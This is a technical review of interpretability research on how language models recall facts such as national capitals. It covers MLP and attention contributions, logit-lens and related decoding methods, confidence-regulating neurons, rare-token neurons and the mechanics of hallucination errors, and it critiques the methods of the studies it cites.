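If a fixed vector favours Helsinki over Stockholm by 0.5, it raises the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.5 on the Finland prompt and lowers it by 0.5 on the Sweden prompt, so its average effect is zero. Lv and colleagues mostly rely on the logit difference between capital and country, which doesn't distinguish any of the three accounts from the others.

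### MLP output that depends on the subject

Yan and Jia provide stronger evidence that MLPs can write something specific to the subject. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists of cities, three songs by an artist, or three films with an actor, and measured how much each layer contributed to the first token of every answer. Attention in the middle layers mainly raised the score of the subject's name. Attention contributed almost nothing to the answers, apart from a small rise at layer 25 that was clearest for cities. The MLPs raised the scores of all three answers much more than attention did.

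Yan and Jia next blocked the last position from attending to the subject in every layer. The MLPs then contributed less to all three answers, as expected if heads deliver the subject and the MLPs use it to write the answers. The MLPs also use earlier answers. Blocking attention to the first city in the list, for example, reduced the MLPs' contribution to the second and third.

This could still be a general boost to all cities. Yan and Jia tracked only the answers that the model went on to give, so the MLPs may have contributed less to every city after the block. Measuring the MLPs' contribution to Paris and Lagos on a prompt about China would show whether they did.

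The song results are harder to explain as MLPs boosting a class of tokens, because almost any word can begin a song title. The model's answers for Ed Sheeran include "Shape of You" and "Thinking Out Loud", so the measured tokens are "Shape" and "Thinking". If the MLPs promote "Shape" when the artist is Ed Sheeran, and promote it less without access to his name, their output probably depends on the specific artist. Attention promoted the answers less for songs and films than for cities, which leaves more of the promotion to the MLPs.

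Even so, the model may retrieve the songs before the late MLPs. Early layers could retrieve them at the artist's name, and attention heads could then carry the result forward in a form that the unembedding doesn't convert into "Shape", in which case the late MLPs would only translate it. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot separate recall from the amplification of knowledge already in the residual stream, and that the two may alternate from layer to layer. They also kept only cases in which the model gave three correct answers. Llama did so for 12.6% of the artists and Mistral for 9.9%, so the sample probably excludes the least familiar artists.

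Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace individual neurons instead of whole MLPs. In one of their tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found a circuit in which small sets of neurons handle particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state. Changing these neurons' activity changed the model's answer.

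Their method multiplies a neuron's activation on a prompt, or the change in its activation between two prompts, by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the logit difference. To get that estimate with a single backward pass, they treat attention weights, normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. On a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject, about 200 neurons in the base Llama-3.1-8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the logit difference when they set every other neuron's activation to its average over a dataset.

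If every prompt in the dataset asks for a capital, these averages preserve any boost to all capitals, as the averages in Lv and colleagues' path patching did. This test therefore detects neurons that contribute to $\delta$ but tends to miss those that produce $\bar{m}$, whereas the intercept in Lv and colleagues' decomposition captures only the shared part. Arora and colleagues show that MLP neurons can encode a specific intermediate answer such as Texas, but this doesn't show that a late MLP writes Austin in one large step, because the neurons in such a circuit may be in different layers and at different positions.

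### A large contribution to a word the model avoids

The largest late contributions in these studies come from an unusual task in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. For example, it might have to complete "The capital of France is" without writing "Paris". Rana divided the 2,500 prompts equally among facts, idioms, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal scenarios.

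With or without the ban, the MLPs in the later layers all raised the expected word's logit, and their contributions grew sharply toward layer 27, the last of the model's 28. The table shows layer 27's contributions, in logits, for prompts on which the model would have given the expected word a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban.

| Outcome with the ban | Prompts | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
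| The model avoided the word | 465 | +9.66 | −1.18 |
| The model used the word | 438 | +12.43 | −0.78 |

When the model avoided the word, the last MLP still added almost ten logits to it, so a spike of that size doesn't mean that the model will choose the word. The amounts are uncentred and reported without figures for competing words, so the same MLP may have added just as much to whatever the model wrote instead.

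The MLP's contribution to the word's logit was 2.77 higher when the model used the word than when it didn't, compared with 0.40 higher for attention. Without the ban, the contributions for the two groups of prompts were nearly identical, so the MLP seems to respond to how well the instruction has taken effect. But part of the difference comes from how Rana sorted the prompts, which was by whether the word appeared in the model's most likely answer. The word could appear there only if its final logit was high.

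Rana also replaced the residual stream and attention outputs in the banned runs with those from runs without the ban, but never replaced an MLP's output alone. The largest effect came from replacing the stream after layer 27, which raised the word's probability by 0.38 when the model had avoided it. No layers follow layer 27, so this replacement reproduces the prediction from the run without the ban and can't isolate what the last MLP caused.

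These numbers don't transfer easily to the Finland prompt. The banned word is in the instruction, so the MLP could be responding to a copy that attention brought forward. Rana's averages also mix facts with idioms and surreal scenarios, and the last layer behaves differently from other late layers.

### Selecting the answer or amplifying it

A late MLP can amplify an answer in two ways. It can respond to Helsinki's lead by adding more to Helsinki than to Stockholm, or it can raise both equally, which helps them against every other word. There is little evidence for the first. In Lv and colleagues' decomposition of layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the MLP adds back about a tenth of the stream it receives, including any trace of the capital, but the final normalisation undoes this uniform scaling.

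The evidence is much better that late MLPs boost the whole class of answers, as in the earlier invented example. For capitals in Pythia-2.8B, and probably in GPT-2 small, they mostly help the model produce some capital. Which capital it produces depends mainly on what attention heads and earlier layers have already added to the residual stream.

The results for songs and films suggest that this doesn't hold for every relation. Capitals and sports form small classes of recognisable words, so an MLP can make the whole class more likely while the attention heads favour one member of it. Song titles don't form such a class. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the late MLPs seem to supply at least some of the information that makes one title more likely than another, although an earlier layer may have retrieved it. These models are also newer and instruction-tuned, so the kind of relation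 may not be the only reason for the difference.

None of these studies reports how much attention and MLPs each contribute to a rare name on the same prompts, and perhaps no published study does. Chughtai and colleagues come closest because they measured both, but they focused on common answers such as well-known countries and sports. They say their findings also hold for less common words, although individual components often promote those words less clearly.

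Chughtai and colleagues found that, on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the strongest relation head ranks England, the Netherlands and France among its top countries, while the MLPs put Niger and Burkina Faso near the top. If MLPs generally boost less familiar names more, they could offset heads that favour familiar ones. This would help Niger compete with France on every prompt about a country, even when the answer is France. The researchers didn't compare names by frequency, so this is only a possibility.

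An experiment could separate lookup from amplification more cleanly by removing the component that points toward Helsinki from the residual stream just before the late MLP, while keeping the component for Finland. If the MLP looks up the capital, its output should still favour Helsinki over Stockholm, but if it only amplifies an existing lead, that preference should disappear. The directions for a country and its capital probably overlap, so removing one would partly damage the other, and the experiment would need the same removal for Stockholm as a control.

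## When the answer becomes visible, and what the last layer does to it

The logit lens gives some idea of when the model could first have named Helsinki, because it shows the city's rank in the residual stream after every layer. The amounts that attention and MLPs add to Helsinki's logit don't show this. In GPT-2, the capital often ranks first before the last layer and then falls below a word such as "the". A 2026 study of newer models seems to find the opposite, that most correct answers don't become visible until the very end.

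### Capitals that lead and then lose

In the podcast lesson *When Knowledge Battles Noise in GPT Models*, Blackwell applies the logit lens to "The capital of Finland is". After 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers, Helsinki ranks first with a probability of 46%, but after the twelfth, "the" ranks above it. In GPT-2 XL, Helsinki's probability gets close to 100% at layer 41 of 48, but "the" is still narrowly ahead at the output. When the larger model continued from "The capital of France is", it wrote "the" and then "city of Paris", so it still had access to the fact even though its first word wasn't the answer.

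Lv and colleagues found the same decline in GPT-2 small. After the capital overtakes the country's name at layer 10 (Blackwell's layer 11, because they count from zero), both lose probability sharply. The drop is smaller when the prompt includes worked examples. Merullo and colleagues had described the capital as holding its position through the final layers, but they tracked its rank, and a token can stay in first place while its probability falls, for example from 60% to 20%.

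Other words also lose their lead. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ran GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and decoded each layer with the tuned lens, which adjusts for differences between layers. The correct next token ranked first after at least one layer in 47% of cases, but at the output in only 39%. About one in six correct tokens that ever ranked first therefore lost that position, although some early leads were probably lucky guesses of common words. On the same text, the last layer raised accuracy from 37.3% to 39.0%, so it helps on average even though it hurts on bare prompts about capitals.

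### Answers that appear only at the end

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the correct answer enters the top ten:

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{rank}_{\ell}(y) \le 10\}$$

Here $y$ is the first token of the answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around falsehoods people often repeat. In Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of 817 answers (85.9%) did not enter the top ten at any intermediate layer. Gao calls this late crystallisation and concludes that facts become explicit abruptly at the end of the network.

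If the answer never enters the top ten before the last layer, Gao assigns it to the last layer, whatever its rank there, and labels this category "final / never". When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose among listed answers, it gave the correct one the highest probability on only 22% of the questions, so the correct answer may never have entered the top ten in many of the 702 cases. Answers in TruthfulQA are also often whole sentences, and the first token of a sentence may contain little information about the fact.

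As a control, Gao ran the same measurement on a task in which the model classifies a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. The table gives the share of answers that stayed outside the top ten until the last layer.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 2.0% |

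Gao cites the low sentiment figures for Qwen and Mistral as evidence that late appearance is specific to facts. Gao sets aside Pythia's and Gemma's scores of 100% because those models can't do the sentiment task without examples. But this means that a model can score 100% by failing the task, and the same could be true of the factual questions. In a small test of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on facts fell to 37.3%, so part of the original figure may reflect a base model's uncertainty about how to begin an answer.

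Counting only questions where the correct token reaches the top ten at the output would remove most of this ambiguity. It would also make the results easier to compare with those for GPT-2, which come from prompts about the capitals of well-known countries.

The two measures don't contradict each other. If Helsinki enters the top ten at layer 10 of GPT-2 but ranks below "the" at layer 11, it still counts as an early appearance under Gao's measure. The results do differ, though, because in Qwen2.5-7B none of the 817 correct tokens ranked first before the last layer. Neither study ran the other's prompts, so the difference could come from the model or the questions.

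### How much of the delay comes from the lens

The logit lens can miss an answer that is already in the residual stream in another form. Two other lenses try to correct for this by transforming the vector before decoding it. The three scores for a token $y$ at layer $\ell$ are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit lens:}\quad & u_y \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x^{\ell}) \\
\text{tuned lens:}\quad & u_y \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(A_{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\ell}) \\
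\text{J-lens:}\quad & u_y \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(J_{\ell}\, x^{\ell})
\end{aligned}$$

*LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that researchers train the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. For the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, researchers estimate how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the top of the network, then average over many texts to get the matrix $J_\ell$.

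Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the J-lens with the logit lens in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model may answer by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Of the 46 questions of this form, they analysed the 25 that the model answered correctly. At the city's name, the J-lens placed the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens.

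That fifteen-layer gap applies to the intermediate step, Texas, not to the answer. At "Dallas", the model has to predict the next word of the prompt, "is", while keeping Texas available for later positions. The logit lens detects words the model is about to produce at the current position, so it is unlikely to show Texas there. The J-lens also detects information that later positions will use. At layer 8, the two lenses' directions for the same word are almost perpendicular (average cosine 0.06), and they converge only near the top layer.

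Interventions suggest that the model uses what the J-lens finds. Zahedi and colleagues removed the part of the vector at "Dallas" that pointed toward Texas and added a larger part pointing toward California. At layer 21, such swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs with J-lens directions, compared with 38% with logit-lens directions. This confirms that the model uses the state at layer 21, but not that it already does so at layer 7.

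The choice of lens matters much less for the answers themselves. In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemma to reason step by step and looked for the final answer at every position before the reasoning began. Among single-fact questions that Gemma got right, the answer ranked first at one or more of these positions in 89% of cases with the logit lens and 92% with the J-lens. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5%. The correct answer first ranked top at a median layer of 25 with the logit lens and 24 with the J-lens. For questions that combined two facts, the median layers were 26 and 24.

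These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that facts become visible only in the last layer. The comparison with Gao is inexact, because Zahedi and colleagues searched many positions, used an instruction-tuned model and kept only correct answers. But those differences also give reason to doubt that the 85.9% figure applies to successful recall.

A lens can also show a word that plays little part in the computation. Texas becomes visible at the last position shortly before Austin does, yet replacing it there with another state produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs. When Texas was replaced with California on the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". An intervention is therefore needed to establish whether the answer depends on Finland, Helsinki or any other related word that appears at the last position.

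The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The early lead of capitals in GPT-2 is therefore unlikely to be an error specific to the logit lens.

Gao checked the Qwen result with the tuned lens and got almost the same rate, 85.7%, but the two lenses gave the same first layer for only 74.9% of the questions. So at least 11% of the answers that were late under the logit lens appeared earlier under the tuned lens, and nearly as many changed in the other direction. The averages imply that answers that appeared before the end did so around layer 23 with the logit lens and layer 8 with the tuned lens. Some of the very early appearances may be common opening words, which a lens trained to imitate final predictions could rank highly before any fact is available.

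More importantly, the tuned lens can't remove the ambiguity about "never". It is trained to predict the model's final output, so if that output doesn't favour the correct answer, training doesn't push the lens to show the answer at earlier layers.

Gao also removed the final normalisation and found exactly the same rate, and treats this as evidence that late crystallisation is a property of the residual stream. But removing the normalisation could have changed the ranks only through its learned gains, because dividing every logit by the same number can't change their order.

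### Lowering the capital in the last layer

Lv and colleagues propose that the last layer protects the model from overconfidence. During training, the loss is $-\ln p$ when the model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next. Suppose Helsinki follows "The capital of Finland is" in 20% of texts and other words follow in the rest. If those other words are treated as one alternative, the average loss is 0.65 nats when the model gives Helsinki 46%, and 0.50 nats when it gives Helsinki 20%. Lowering Helsinki's probability can therefore improve the prediction of ordinary text, even though it makes the answer less useful to someone asking for the capital.

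In GPT-2 small, most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. Some of them write common tokens such as "the", "and" and "a" into the last position. When Lv and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the last position, the capital's probability after the layer's attention rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

The last MLP lowers the capital further. The researchers used the same regression as for the earlier MLPs to estimate the part of its output that is the same for every prompt. This vector had a cosine similarity of 0.933 with the average unembedding row, where each row is weighted by how often its token occurs in text. They interpret the vector as a push toward a typical token. The cosine alone is weak evidence for this, because a component shared by all the rows would raise every logit equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. The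 vector's alignment with the direction from the capital to the average token was low in GPT-2 small, but 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large.

Subtracting the vector gives more direct evidence, since the capital's final probability in GPT-2 small was 25.93% with this correction. The paper's main text gives the uncorrected figure as 5.53%, but the appendix gives 15.51%. One explanation, which the paper doesn't state, is that 5.53% is the normal output and 15.51% already includes the change to attention. Each correction would then add about ten percentage points.

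The corrections also worked on other models and tasks, which led Lv and colleagues to call the mechanism universal. But they had word frequencies only for the GPT-2 family, and they describe their explanation of the last MLP as anecdotal. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports something similar when Qwen2.5-3B counts letters in a word. The last layer's attention lowered the correct count's probability by about 9 percentage points, and its MLP lowered it by another 8. The result shows that late suppression also occurs outside GPT-2 and with answers other than names, although counting isn't factual recall.

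### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identified individual neurons that could be responsible for some of this. One group, called entropy neurons, has large output vectors that barely affect any token's logit directly, because most of each vector lies in directions that the unembedding shrinks almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

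These neurons affect the prediction through the final normalisation. They add a long vector in an ignored direction, which increases the scale $\rho$, and dividing by a larger $\rho$ shrinks all the logits. In the earlier invented example, Helsinki had a logit of 8.4 and Stockholm 7.1. If an entropy neuron increased $\rho$ by 25%, these would become 6.72 and 5.68. Helsinki would still rank above Stockholm, but it would be 2.8 times as probable instead of 3.7 times.

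To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once allowing $\rho$ to change and once holding it fixed. For some entropy neurons, most of the effect on the model's loss disappeared when $\rho$ was fixed. Direct logit attribution always holds $\rho$ fixed, so it would assign almost no effect to these neurons.

Entropy neurons can make GPT-2 less confident in Helsinki, but they can't put "the" ahead of it, because shrinking all the logits preserves their order. Another group, token frequency neurons, can change the order. They shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

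$$\Delta z_y = c\left(\log f_y - \overline{\log f}\right)$$

If "the" is 1,000 times as frequent as "Helsinki" and $c$ is 0.2, this raises the logit of "the" by about 1.4 relative to that of "Helsinki". $c$ can also be negative. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

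The neurons' effects fit the idea that models lower their confidence to limit the loss from errors. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident wrong ones. When a passage was repeated, limiting this neuron's activity reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test prompts about capitals, so it's unclear how much of the drop in Helsinki's probability comes from these neurons.

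### An MLP that corrects predictions

Balogh studied all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small and concluded that it corrects predictions instead of retrieving facts. Seven of the neurons are active on most ordinary text. The MLP raised the correct next token's probability by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were. It seems to help most when the model is uncertain and to do slight harm when the prediction is already good.

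Balogh looked for stored facts by running 160 prompts and adding up the outputs of roughly 3,040 neurons, leaving out 27 whose functions he had described. The correct token reached the top ten in only 18 cases, mostly tightly constrained completions such as "second" after "300,000 km per". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and Paris ranked 6,092nd on a prompt about France.

In a separate experiment with 20 prompts, he removed the 20 neurons that an attribution method ranked as most important for each fact. The probability of the correct token rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points, and it increased on 17 of the prompts. Removing neurons that stored the fact should have lowered it, so this is good evidence that these neurons don't supply the answer.

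Balogh concludes that the facts arrive through attention, partly because removing attention heads lowered the correct token's probability. But the drop was only 1.4 percentage points, and the experiments don't rule out a contribution from earlier MLPs, such as the layer 10 MLP that Lv and colleagues studied.

Five of the 27 neurons that Balogh describes are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in the same model. Balogh decodes the output of three of them as a push toward words such as "the" and "in". But if their outputs lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, they directly add very little to the logits of even the highest-ranked words. Their main effect would then be to increase $\rho$. This could also explain part of the increase after the knockout, since removing neurons that flatten the predictions tends to raise the probability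 of the token that is already most likely.

### Unreviewed reports of suppression

Two independent reports, neither peer-reviewed, make broader claims about suppression of factual answers. A post on the Hugging Face forum, *Found consistent internal activation patterns preceding hallucinations in GPT-2*, reports that correct capitals peaked in blocks 10 and 11 and then fell in block 12 on all 20,000 prompts tested. The fall agrees in direction with Lv and colleagues, but a result with no exceptions needs checking, because the way the author selected or scored the prompts could have produced it.

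*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025) reports suppression in the first layer of GPT-2 medium. Removing three heads there raised the model's preference for factual answers by 0.40–0.85 in logit difference. If this result holds, the last layer is not the only source of hedging in GPT-2 models.

### Interpreting a spike in the last layer

A large contribution from the last layer is in one respect easier to interpret than one from a middle layer, because no later component can cancel it or respond to it. Only the final normalisation separates the layer's output from the logits. If the last MLP adds much more to Helsinki's logit than to the average token's, it favours Helsinki in the output, though not necessarily over Stockholm.

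The spike doesn't show that the last layer looked up the fact. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding vector from the same prompt about Japan. Doing this at any layer up to 21 changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo, but doing it from layer 22 onward had no effect. The later positions had therefore already received the necessary information from the country's name a dozen layers before the end. A spike in the final layer of such a model would come long after that transfer, although the last position might still be converting the information into a city.

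An answer's late appearance in the logit lens is not independent evidence that the last layer retrieves it either. In Rana's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the last MLP added about ten logits to the expected word. An answer that depends on such a large final contribution will rank lower one layer earlier whether the MLP looks it up or translates it from another form already present, so the low rank and the logit increase may both reflect the same step.

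*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, states that attribution in factual recall often finds a single "knowledge-producing" layer responsible for most of the boost to the correct token. This assumes that the layer that contributes most also produces the knowledge. In GPT-2 small, the last layer's attention and MLP both lower the capital's score, so any positive spike has to come from an earlier layer. The last layer's negative contribution doesn't mean that the model lacks the fact.

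Swapping the last layer's output between the Finland and Norway prompts would be more informative. If the swap changes which capital leads, researchers could use a J-lens or tuned lens just before that layer to check whether Helsinki already leads Oslo there. A clear lead would mean the last layer isn't the source of the choice, but if neither lens shows one, both may have missed it.

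## Whether rare answers take a different route

Experiments on factual recall mostly use famous capitals such as Paris, London and Tokyo, so they can't show whether a model follows the same steps to retrieve Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar. Models do get rare facts wrong more often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a model with public training data, through six stages of training. The probability of correct recall rose roughly in line with the logarithm of a fact's frequency in that data. But the same mechanism working more weakly on rare facts would also produce this trend.

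For some relations, one linear map can turn a model's representation of a subject into a representation of the answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that in OLMo and GPT-J, such a map was much more likely to exist when the relation's subjects and answers often occurred together in the training text. Frequency may therefore affect the form in which a model stores facts as well as how strongly it stores them. The result compares whole relations, though, so it doesn't show that Finland and Myanmar differ within the relation "has capital".

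### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

Two studies from 2025 searched the last MLP of GPT-2 and Pythia models for neurons that specialise in rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, sampled 25,088 tokens from web text. They left out the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and classed the lowest 15% of the remaining frequency range as rare and the rest as common.

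They then fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}_{i}\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the normal loss on a token and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss with neuron $i$ fixed. For common tokens, influence fell with neuron rank following a power law. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons formed a plateau above that curve. Liu and colleagues call these rare-token neurons.

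*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, with a plateau of 15 to 20 neurons. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in that layer, so the plateau is closer to 0.3% of the layer than 1%. The paper also uses two definitions of "rare". The main text splits tokens at the median frequency, while the appendix counts a token as rare below 100 occurrences and common above 10,000.

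Because $I_i$ uses the absolute change in loss, it doesn't show whether a neuron helps or hurts rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found neurons of both kinds.

The measure also exaggerates effects on improbable tokens. If a neuron adds a small amount $\delta$ to a token's logit, the loss falls by about $(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The same $\delta = 0.1$ lowers the loss by 0.01 for a token at 90% and by 0.099 for one at 1%, so a large $I_i$ doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution to the logit. This exaggeration can't explain the plateau by itself, because it would raise the whole curve for rare tokens and not just the top of it.

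The plateau could come from neurons that adjust predictions in general. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons and token frequency neurons in the last MLPs of GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, and both kinds could strongly affect the loss on rare tokens without storing facts. The plateau neurons also tend to be active together, as expected if they make a shared adjustment. Liu and colleagues adopted Stolfo and colleagues' ablation method but don't report whether the plateau neurons overlap with the entropy and token frequency neurons.

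A neuron that raises the score of every rare token would raise Naypyidaw's score relative to common tokens such as "the" and "a". It would do so equally on the Finland prompt, where Naypyidaw is the wrong answer.

### Attention to common and rare tokens

Liu and colleagues also asked whether particular attention heads route rare tokens to these neurons. Attention patterns in the last two layers had a correlation of 0.89 between rare and common tokens. They also measured how concentrated the attention was with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a head spreads its attention evenly and approaches one when it attends to a single position. The average coefficient was 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

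Removing attention heads gave a similar result. In GPT-2 XL, Liu found that removing the most influential head reduced the plateau neurons' activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 45.3%. These neurons therefore seem to receive information from many heads rather than depend on any single one.

The two papers give identical figures for the correlation, the concentration and the p-value, so the second is probably not an independent replication. The p-value of 0.43 means only that the test did not detect a difference. Showing that attention is equally concentrated in both cases would require a narrow confidence interval around zero for that difference.

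The larger problem is that attention patterns don't show what a head writes. A head could attend equally to "Finland" and "Myanmar" but raise only Helsinki's logit.

The last two layers are also a poor place to look for heads that promote a capital. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, Chughtai and colleagues found heads in layers 17 and 22 that promote facts about the subject. Rare tokens in web text also include word fragments and technical terms, most of which don't answer factual questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested question answering, and Liu describes the findings as correlational. The findings are evidence against a special set of late heads for rare tokens, but they don't show whether heads promote rare capitals as strongly as common ones.

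### Failing to look up the subject, or to select the answer

Wrong answers can show which step is fragile. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts and sorted the errors by what the MLPs wrote at the subject's last token. If the logit lens placed the right answer in the top 1% of the vocabulary after at least one MLP, they assumed that the model had looked up the fact but failed to select it, and called this an extraction error. If the right answer never reached the top 1%, they called the mistake an enrichment error.

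| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment errors (share of errors) | Extraction errors (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues describe the subjects of enrichment errors as relatively unknown. In their example, a model completes "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December", where the dataset expects a place. They measured association by the dot product of the subject's and answer's input embeddings, and did not count how often each subject appeared in training. For enrichment errors, this averaged 0.47 with the right answer and 0.81 with the wrong one, compared with 1.17 and 1.69 for extraction errors. So the model seems to associate little with the subject when enrichment fails, whereas in extraction errors it associates the subject strongly with the right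 answer but even more strongly with the wrong one.

A causal test supports the distinction between enrichment and extraction errors. The researchers added noise to the subject's embedding and kept the cases where this moved the model toward the right answer. They then swapped individual MLP and attention outputs between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs at the subject had the largest effects on enrichment errors, and late attention at the last position had the largest effects on extraction errors.

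The study tested only those two kinds of output, so it doesn't test the MLP half of the two-part account. If a late MLP at the last position failed to promote the right name, the experiment could not detect the failure, and the sorting rule would usually classify the case as extraction.

The 1% cutoff is also generous. If ranks were random and independent between layers, an unrelated token would reach the top 1% at least once in 32 layers with a probability of

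$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 28\%$$

Ranks in neighbouring layers are surely correlated, which lowers this figure, but popular place names probably rank high for many subjects, which raises it. In some of the apparent extraction errors, the model may never have looked up the fact.

GPT-J and Pythia answered about the same number of prompts correctly, but their proportions of the two errors are almost reversed. Both models were trained on the Pile, so how often a subject appears in the training text can't explain the difference. The models may store facts differently, or the logit lens may work better on one of them.

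*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models had encoded facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages at rates approaching those for the most-viewed fifth, but had more trouble recalling the rare facts without reasoning first. A rare fact is therefore not necessarily missing from the model. The models tested include Gemini-3-Pro, which is far more capable than GPT-J, and a small model may lack facts that a large one holds. The finding is also compatible with weak enrichment, since the early layers can fail to bring up a fact that is present in the weights.

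### Where the right name ranks when the model is confidently wrong

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined errors that models make with great confidence. They used 22,267 questions from two sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

An answer counted as confident if $\bar{p}$ was at least 0.95. Among confident correct answers from Mistral-7B, the first token of the right name ranked first 94.4% of the time. Among confident wrong answers, it ranked first 3.8% of the time for the instruction-tuned model and 4.1% for the base model.

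Much of this contrast follows from how the researchers formed the groups. The models always chose the highest-ranked token, so when an answer is correct, the first token of a right name will nearly always have ranked first. A wrong answer can begin that way only if the model chooses a wrong token later, as when it writes "New" and then "Orleans" instead of "York". The gap between 94.4% and about 4% would appear even if nothing in the network acted on the right name.

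Huang and colleagues describe the right name as suppressed, but its low rank doesn't show that any component lowered its score, because the network may never have raised it. Direct logit attribution could distinguish the two cases.

Comparing the wrong answers with one another reveals more about rarity. The researchers treat PopQA as a source of obscure facts and TriviaQA as a source of common ones.

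| Model | Questions | Confident errors examined | Right name in top 100 | Median rank of right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 320 | 65.3% | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 180 | 91.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 310 | 81.0% | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 190 | 93.7% | 5 |

When the fact is obscure, the correct name tends to be much further from being the model's top prediction. This fits weak retrieval better than close competition between two well-supported names. The datasets also differ in the relations they cover and in question phrasing, so popularity may not be the only cause. PopQA lists Wikipedia page views for each subject, so splitting its questions by page views would test the effect of popularity more cleanly.

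Splitting names into tokens complicates both measures. Once the model has written the first piece of a name, the others may be nearly certain. A wrong one-token name needs a probability of 0.95 to count as confident. If a wrong name has four pieces and the last three are certain, the first needs only

$$0.95^{4} \approx 0.81$$

So a model can have less confidence in a long name and still pass the threshold. Ranks have a related problem, because the first piece of a name is ranked against pieces of other names. In Mistral-7B, 27.3% of the tokens ranked second to fifth during these errors were punctuation or fragments of one or two characters. A right answer whose first piece ranks sixth may therefore have fewer than five other names ahead of it.

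Confident errors develop across the layers much like confident correct answers. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the output token became the top-ranked token and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average when it was wrong, and from layer 27.3 when it was right. In both groups, its lead over the second-ranked token stayed near zero for most of the network, then grew to more than 4 logits in the last few layers. A sharp late rise in a name's lead therefore doesn't indicate that the name is correct.

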